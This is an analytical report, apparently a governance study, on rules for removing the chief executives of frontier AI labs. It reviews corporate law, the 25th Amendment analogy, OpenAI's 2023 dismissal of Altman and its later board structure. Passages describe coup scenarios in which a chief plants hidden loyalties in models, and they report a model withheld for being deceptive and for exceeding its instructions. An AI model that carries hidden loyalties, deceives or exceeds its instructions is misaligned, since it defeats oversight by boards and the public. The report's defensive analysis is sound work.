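# Designing removal triggers for the chief executives of frontier AI laboratories

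## What is a removal trigger, and why might an AI lab need one for its chief?

A removal trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for taking power away from the person who runs an organisation. It specifies who may act, on what grounds, by what vote and by what procedure. This report is about how such a rule could work at a frontier AI lab, a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. "Chief" means the lab's chief executive officer, or whoever actually directs the lab if that is someone else.

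Every trigger has five parts. The holder is the person or body that may use it. The grounds are the facts the holder must show. If the rule requires none, the holder can remove the chief "without cause". The threshold is the number or share of votes needed. The procedure covers notice, evidence, time limits and appeal. The effect is what the chief loses and for how long. A suspension takes away the chief's powers while someone examines the facts, and a removal permanently ends the chief's time in office.

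*The General Corporation Laws 25th Amendment* (2018), by the law firm Allen Matkins, describes a small working example of a removal trigger in California company law. A board may declare a director's seat vacant once a court has found the director to be of unsound mind or convicted the director of a felony. The board's procedure can be short because a court has already settled the facts. A separate rule in the same code lets the state's Superior Court remove a director for specified causes if shareholders with at least 10 percent of any class of shares bring a suit.

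### Who can already dismiss a chief

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect directors, and directors appoint and dismiss the officers, including the chief executive. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter sets out the rules that matter most in the United States, because many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The board manages the company or directs its management. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers serve, and the statute lists no grounds for dismissing them. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can therefore meet and three of them can dismiss the chief. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, so a chief who sits on the board can prevent this by refusing to sign.

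Many chiefs also sit on the board, and many own stock. Dismissing a chief as an officer ends neither of those roles. Removing a director takes a vote of stockholders holding a majority of the shares entitled to vote, and usually requires cause if directors serve staggered terms. If one class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove that director without cause. So a dismissed chief may keep a board seat and its vote for some time. A chief who is also the controlling stockholder, with enough votes to choose most of the directors, can respond to a dismissal by replacing the directors who voted for it.

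Stockholders have limited direct power over the chief. Delaware law entrusts a company's management to its directors, whom the courts treat as the stockholders' elected representatives. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, reasoning that choosing officers is among a board's most important functions. According to a note on the case, *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, stockholders can hold the power to remove officers only if the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, expressly reserves it for them. Otherwise they have to change the board first.

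Some labs add a public purpose to this chain by becoming public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in the company's charter. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo notes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation.

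The public benefit corporation form widens what directors may weigh when they judge a chief, but it gives the public no say. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe members of the public no duty on account of the stated benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI was raising money in October 2024 at a valuation of $150 billion, and stockholders of an unlisted company at that valuation would need $3 billion of stock to sue. Directors also satisfy their duties with any informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. This standard protects a board whether it gives up profit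 by dismissing a reckless chief or decides to keep one.

### The incapacitated chief and the dangerous chief

A removal trigger for a lab's chief has to cover two different kinds of people. The incapacitated chief is unconscious, seriously ill, held captive or so impaired that nobody can rely on his or her decisions. Nobody disputes what should happen when the incapacity is obvious, but slow decline is harder because colleagues have to decide when the chief has become too impaired to stay. The dangerous chief is able to do the job but is using the lab, or preparing to use it, to do grave harm or seize power. This chief will contest the facts and will probably control much of the evidence.

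*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that a dangerous chief is a serious risk. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight and officials to administer, and any of them can refuse. A company chief with a criminal plan likewise needs engineers to carry it out, and one of them may balk or go to the press. AI systems that can do the engineers' work remove that obstacle, even if nobody built them with a crime in mind. In one of the paper's scenarios, a lab trains an AI replacement for its senior engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management prevails by arguing that these would reduce productivity. The finished system will follow unethical but legal instructions, which could include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model.

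A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while secretly working for someone else. In April 2025, "AI-Enabled Coups" argued that planting such a loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would be very hard, because it took so much technical work. Once AI does the research, a chief could order that work without any human colleague knowing. Each generation of models could then build the same loyalty into the next, until governments and armies were buying systems that answered to one person. The chief may also have better tools than anyone else, because labs use new models internally for months before release. A chief could demand an unmonitored copy without safeguards, citing productivity or legal risk, and use it to plan a coup.

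No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI that beats top human experts at research, strategy and hacking. Coups that rely on hidden loyalties would also require governments or armies to use AI widely. Its authors grant that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they think several labs of similar strength could keep watch on one another. But the concern that bears on a removal trigger arises well short of a coup. If the staff's ability to refuse orders helps restrain a chief, that restraint weakens as AI takes over the staff's work, and a board that waits too long may find nobody left to carry out its decision.

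Forethought puts little emphasis on dismissal in its list of remedies. It recommends strong independent boards, security that holds even against the most senior executives, and AI systems that refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or the shareholders. The last recommendation matters for any removal trigger, because a chief executive with sole control of an AI system with superhuman strategic ability would be very hard for a board to remove.

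The main argument against a trigger is that boards, courts and markets already restrain chiefs. A Delaware board can dismiss its chief by majority vote if a quorum is present, without any special trigger. Stockholders can sue, and customers, investors and engineers can leave for a rival. A trigger might even do harm. If it lists grounds for removal, the chief's lawyers may argue that the board can now act only on those grounds. Drafters should therefore state that a trigger adds to the board's ordinary power and does not replace it.

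The reply is weaker as a reason to do nothing. The ordinary restraints work best against incompetence, theft and poor results, all of which cost stockholders money. But a chief gathering dangerous power inside an AI lab may be making the stockholders rich, and the people at risk are mostly outsiders with no vote and no standing to sue. Competition helps only while competitors are close behind, and Forethought expects rising costs and faster progress to reduce their number.

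### The model people borrow from the US Constitution

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is unable to do the job and cannot or will not admit it. The vice president becomes acting president as soon as he or she and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments, nine people in all, send the leaders of both houses of Congress a written declaration that the president is unable to serve. The president can contest this by declaring in writing that no inability exists, and then takes the powers back unless the vice president and department heads repeat their declaration within 4 days. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, and must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of both houses vote in that time to prevent it, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2018. Nobody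 has ever invoked the section, according to the Yale legal clinic's guidance in Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026).

The section appeals to designers because it combines a fast handover with a firm timetable and an automatic return for a leader who turns out to be fit. *A Congressional Incapacity Amendment to the United States Constitution*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review, proposes a similar procedure for members of Congress. Allen Matkins compares the section with California's rule on directors and finds the directors better protected in one respect, because a court must rule on a director's mental state before the board can act.

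A company lacks most of the institutions that make the 25th Amendment's procedure work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *The 25th Amendment's Gatekeeper* that the procedure can't be used against a president's will unless the vice president agrees. Voters elected the vice president to be ready to take over, but a lab's second-in-command has no such mandate and may owe the post to the chief. The department heads are also the president's own appointees, which Just Security presents as a deliberate safeguard against opportunism. A lab that copied this arrangement would give the trigger to the executives with the most to lose by using it. A lab also has no Congress to settle the dispute. The closest equivalent is a stockholder vote, which the chief may control.

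The two-thirds requirement protects a president whom the country elected and whom the cabinet has no other power to dismiss. The public does not elect a lab's chief, and an ordinary board can already dismiss one by simple majority, so a lab that adopted the two-thirds rule for dismissals would make its chief harder to remove.

The grounds are also a poor fit. Inability can be brief. Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's main drafter, gave the example of a president unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles were in flight. But Just Security concludes that inability cannot cover disputes over policy or law, and that impeachment is the better route against a corrupt president. The clinic leaves open the case of a president bent on a course that would endanger the country or the world. Section 4 is therefore a reasonable starting point for dealing with an incapacitated chief, but it offers little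 help with a dangerous one.

### False removal and missed removal

Bayh later recalled that the drafters had worried about a "palace coup", and they set the bar higher than the one for impeachment. The Washington Examiner's *Why invoking the 25th Amendment to oust Trump would never work* argues that they set it too high. The drafters had also wanted to prevent a repeat of Woodrow Wilson's presidency, when his wife and a handful of advisers ran the executive branch while he was incapacitated, and a bar that nobody can clear would let that happen again.

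Those two fears correspond to the two errors any trigger can produce. It can sideline a chief who was neither dangerous nor incapacitated (a false removal), or leave in place one who was dangerous or incapacitated (a missed removal). With the same evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. For example, lowering the threshold or loosening the grounds removes more dangerous chiefs but also more innocent ones. The size of this tradeoff depends on the number of voters and how reliable they are, and is calculated later in this report. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence.

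A wrongful suspension is also easier to undo than a missed removal. A wrongly suspended chief can return, though perhaps to a damaged company. If Forethought is right that the leader of an AI-enabled coup could hold power indefinitely, the harm from the worst missed removal could be permanent. That is a reason to make suspension easier than removal. Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment takes a similar approach, since nine people can displace a president for a few weeks but only Congress can make the change last.

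A removal trigger can balance the errors well on paper and still fail, because a board with the legal power to remove a chief may be unable to use it effectively. OpenAI's board had that power when it voted to dismiss Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back as chief within days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. Caputo identifies a weakness that arises before any vote. Under OpenAI's arrangements in October 2024, one team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer cases to the company's leadership and the board. The chief appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they had no protection against dismissal. If the group thought a risk was not real, it could recommend that nobody act. The directors would therefore have relied on the chief's appointees to tell them if the chief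 was running a dangerous lab.

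## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief in 2023?

OpenAI's board is the only one at a frontier lab to have dismissed a chief executive against his will. In November 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed the whole organisation, including the business behind ChatGPT. Nonprofits have no owners, so no controlling stockholder could outvote or replace the directors, which left them freer to act than most company boards have been.

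OpenAI's board had six members. Three were insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With all six voting, a majority took four votes, so the independent directors needed at least one insider's vote to dismiss Altman.

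### From the vote to the return

Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. The board decided on Thursday, November 16, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account in the AI newsletter The Batch, and announced the dismissal on Friday. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. Altman lost his post and his board seat, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief. The directors said they expected a seamless transition. Brockman lost the chair and was supposed to stay on as an executive, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

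Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal. By Saturday he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff, according to internal documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

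That weekend the remaining directors also spoke to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025, in testimony that a reader later posted online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He recalled a call in which Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who help lead Anthropic, were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and he said the discussions ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Toner has publicly denied both that she brought about the call and that the other directors favoured a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute.

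On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Early on Monday Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad." *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports the exchange from the trial evidence.

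By the end of Monday, November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Sutskever signed the letter too, and said that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). In a television interview the same day, Nadella said Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes" (Fortune, 2023).

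According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, also in The Batch, Shear put further pressure on the board by threatening to resign unless it gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, less than five days after announcing the dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee or customer. He also thanked Microsoft's leaders, who "were ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed.

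### The case against Altman

The directors said very little in public at the time about what Altman had done. Most of the detail came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose and that Microsoft had helped them. At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, jurors heard sworn evidence from most of the people involved in the dismissal.

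Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year. He testified at the trial that he spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026). In his deposition he described that year more as waiting than planning. He said a dismissal was not feasible until several directors had left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

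Sutskever also described in his deposition how he came to write the case against Altman. He raised his concerns with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page document and sent it only to those three, as a self-deleting message. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

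Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several accusations that Sutskever could not have known about firsthand. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to other colleagues whom the document named as witnesses. He answered that it had not occurred to him. He also said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

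Toner and McCauley had their own complaints from years on the board. Toner testified that there was no single cause for the dismissal. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, and his "manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She said she learned of ChatGPT's release after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. She said that Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises and that others in the company were copying his dishonesty.

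Some of the incidents were more serious than others. "The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman" reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he gained nothing from it.

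McCauley also accused Altman of interfering with the board's membership. In October 2023, Toner had published a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise Anthropic. McCauley testified that Altman then lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. If she is right, Altman was trying to change the board shortly before it dismissed him. But Sutskever also thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported Toner's removal, so Altman was not the only source of hostility toward her.

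Murati's testimony is the most useful check on Sutskever's dossier, because she was the source for so much of it. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). She also testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Futurism reports. The dossier had a section on what appears to be the same episode, but Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had not known whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, went through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed that. In 2023, Murati could have given the directors a first-hand account of her conversation with Altman, and Jason Kwon, whose opinion was in dispute, could have confirmed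 or denied it.

At the trial, Altman rejected the accusation of dishonesty. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said he had not known of some of the specific accusations.

None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to their leaving the board. Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies, and Sutskever still holds a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion. The four accounts also overlap partly because Murati's complaints reached the others. But the directors' complaints about the ChatGPT launch and the joint safety committee came from their own dealings with Altman. There is good evidence that the directors had lost trust in him for substantial reasons, but the evidence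 on whether he meant to deceive them is weaker, partly because nobody asked him about the incidents before the vote.

### The review and the verdict

As part of the settlement, the new board promised an independent review. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

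The summary on OpenAI's website is more favourable to the old board than the outcome might suggest. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons. It found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. They had not acted out of worry that OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, that it was moving too fast, that its finances were in trouble, or that it had misled customers, partners or investors. It criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

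A board with discretion may dismiss a chief whom it could also have kept, so WilmerHale's last finding was not a conclusion that the dismissal was wrongful. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith. The published summary omits that phrase and does not describe any of the incidents that destroyed the directors' trust, so readers cannot judge those incidents. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and they recommended that the board endorse his rehiring. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Altman regained his board seat when OpenAI announced the findings.

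Several of the falsehoods alleged in the trial testimony concerned safety reviews. This is still compatible with WilmerHale's finding on safety if the directors objected to being misinformed about the reviews and did not think a particular model was dangerous. Toner's explanation in 2024 fits this reading. According to Fortune (2024), she denied that a technical advance had frightened the board and accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board".

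On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and threw the case out, so the trial did not settle who was right about the 2023 dismissal. Musk said he would appeal.

Because of the finding on timing, the jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach. Musk had asked for Altman and Brockman to lose their positions, and the ruling left open whether a court would ever order that. Nobody had asked the jury to decide whether the directors were justified in dismissing Altman in November 2023. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom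 Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief who falsely claimed that a model needed no safety review. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, but the jury made no finding on them.

### Why the dismissal failed

The directors let Altman return after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. No law required the directors to do so. The board had four members after the dismissal, and although Sutskever had changed sides, the other three could still outvote him. They could have kept Altman out, but OpenAI would probably have lost most of the people who made it valuable.

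The directors hurt their own position by barely explaining the dismissal. Nadella agreed at the trial that a lack of candor would be grounds for firing a chief executive, but he said the board "never gave me a specific answer" about Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'*. He suspected the cause was jealousy or poor communication. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Shear wanted evidence before he would stay. Employees had to choose between a chief they knew and directors who had given them one sentence of accusation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

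But publishing the evidence would probably not have been enough. Murati had supplied much of it and Sutskever had written it up, so they knew the case better than any other executives, yet both turned toward reinstating Altman because they feared the company would collapse. Murati texted Altman early on Monday that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, but she evidently did not think her own complaints justified losing him. She testified that she had wanted him to remain chief and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever likewise said he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

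The thin written case is a less convincing explanation. Most employees had not seen Sutskever's document, so its reliance on second-hand reports cannot have turned them against the board. It may have mattered indirectly. The directors had not checked their evidence, and their main source was now the interim chief, so they had good reason to hesitate before publishing it. The weak inquiry may therefore have contributed to the board's silence, but the testimony does not establish the link. Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience, and at the trial he added that they had received "legal advice that wasn't very good", as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports.

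There is better evidence that the board had no workable succession plan. Its first choice of successor wanted Altman back. The board replaced her within two days, and her replacement threatened to quit. The merger talks with Anthropic look like another attempt to find leaders after dismissing Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". OpenAI had capable executives, and Altman told the staff on his return that the leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him. But nobody had agreed beforehand to take the job and keep it while Altman tried to return. Such a person might have calmed the staff, though the staff might still have signed the same letter.

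Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." He added that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its stake in the technology.

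Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and Musk's lawyer said Microsoft had been instrumental in it. Whichever of them is right, the offer of jobs put pressure on the directors, because it let employees carry out their threat without first raising money or finding computers. The offer also meant that the dismissal might not have kept Altman away from frontier AI, since he could have led much the same team inside Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors would have had no authority over him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter because of this prospect, as she expected Microsoft to care less about safety than OpenAI did.

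Microsoft also had a say in who would oversee Altman afterwards. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors. He objected to two, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the games executive Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

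The directors also disagreed about how much damage they were willing to accept. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and said that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". A board that dismisses a chief for endangering the public might have to accept such a loss. OpenAI's directors had not decided beforehand whether they would. Their stated complaint was about candor, which made destroying the company much harder to defend to its employees.

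Money is the hardest influence to isolate. The independent directors had no equity in OpenAI to protect by backing down. Sutskever did have a stake, and he testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing it. His lawyer would not let him say what he thought it was worth at the time. Employees with equity had an obvious reason to fear a collapse, but they could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, worry about the mission or reluctance to be among the few who refused. Campbell's explanation covers only one of more than 700 signatures. Microsoft's offer and the letter became public on the same day, so their timing does not show how many employees would have been willing to leave without the offer.

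## Can a company's own board or safety committee do it?

A board has real power over its chief executive only if the chief executive cannot replace the board. The head of one small nonprofit appointed two other directors and told them in writing that they could fire him. But the bylaws made him the organisation's sole member, with the exclusive right to remove directors, with or without cause. The directors could have dismissed him as chief executive, but he could then have removed them and rehired himself. He had relied on a passage that makes the directors members as well, not knowing that it applies only if the sole member dies, resigns or becomes incapacitated and has named no successor. When an outside reader pointed this out, he said he ought to correct it.

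Nobody in that case was hiding anything, yet the flaw lasted until an outsider read the bylaws closely. So the first thing to find out at a frontier lab is who chooses the directors, and whether the chief executive can replace them after losing a vote.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI reorganised on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group's equity, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

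The Foundation controls the Group's board through a special share class, Class N common stock, rather than through its 26 percent stake. Class N stock carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and a right to remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Only the Foundation's own directors can decide to give up the Class N stock, under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

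This arrangement protects the Group's directors well against investors. The other stockholders can remove a director only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by a former OpenAI employee and other critics of the deal. If the two-thirds rule counts all the votes and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, the remaining stockholders would need about 90 percent of their own votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacements. Investors who wanted a dismissed chief executive back would therefore have to rely on pressure, as in 2023, rather than on votes.

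The OpenAI Foundation controls the chief executive less directly than it used to. In 2023 a single nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI and dismissed Sam Altman itself. Now the directors of OpenAI Group hire and dismiss its chief executive. If the Foundation's directors want him dismissed and the Group's directors refuse, the Foundation's directors have to replace them with people who will do it.

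The two boards have mostly the same members. OpenAI's account of its structure lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman. All except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two chief executives from finance to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board only. He and Kolter attend the Group's board as non-voting observers. If nobody has left since, the Foundation has 11 directors, 9 of whom make up the Group's entire board.

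The second board adds little. Assume that every director votes and a simple majority decides. Five of the Group's nine directors can dismiss Altman without the Foundation. If only four want to, they lose on the Group's board, but with Kolter and Christiano they make up six of the Foundation's 11 directors, enough to replace the colleagues who outvoted them. If only three want to, they lose on both boards. The two extra directors therefore matter only when exactly four of the Group's directors want to dismiss him. When the Foundation had eight directors and the Group had seven, Kolter's extra vote could never have changed the result.

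Both attorneys general had asked for some separation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of its safety committee, would not sit on the Group's board. Christiano's appointment fulfilled this commitment about a month before the deadline. California also requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent of management, but it lets the Group's board decide who counts as independent.

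Critics doubt that these directors would act against Altman. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the two boards as virtually identical and says the Foundation's directors largely defer to him. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to oust Altman in 2023 but failed, and most of today's directors joined afterward.

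Not For Private Gain raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Nine people owe one set of duties to the Foundation and another to the Group, and if they put the Group first, the Foundation's power to dismiss directors is almost useless. California's remedy is annual training on their duties to the mission, provided in part by the Group's own chief compliance officer.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

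The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. The committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety measures and can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The California agreement also promises the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over what the Group does on safety and security. On those issues, committee members and Group directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

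Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's announcement lists suspending or dismissing the chief executive among the committee's powers. The committee may have other powers, because some of its authority comes from a document of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its analysis. Under the public terms, the committee can act against a release or a safety practice, but its members would have to persuade the rest of the Foundation's board to act against Altman.

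That limit matters most with a dangerous chief executive, who may not want to release anything and could misuse a model inside the company, as in Forethought's scenarios. The committee's power to halt explicitly covers only releases, although the committee oversees model development as well as deployment and its approval right may extend to internal use. A chief executive whose release is blocked still controls the staff, the computers and the unreleased model.

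The committee also comes late in the process. After the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, notes that this leaves the final decision with Altman unless the committee intervenes. Its members are part-time directors of a company with thousands of employees, and *Not For Private Gain* expresses doubt that they can supervise the company without full-time staff and outside experts.

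Even the state of the staff below the board and safety committee is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks from new models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

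In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI gave up a planned October launch, so its safety process can have real consequences. But the explanation came from management, so it is weak evidence about what the committee would do if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee did not.

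The attorneys general also have some leverage. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the Group's mission or in who controls it, a weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. Dismissing the chief executive doesn't require this notice, so the directors could do it on the day they decided to. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, an attorney general could also intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission.

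### The chief who must consent to his own removal

By contrast, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026, so the chief of SpaceX now directs the lab. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) gave June 12 as the date of SpaceX's stock market debut.

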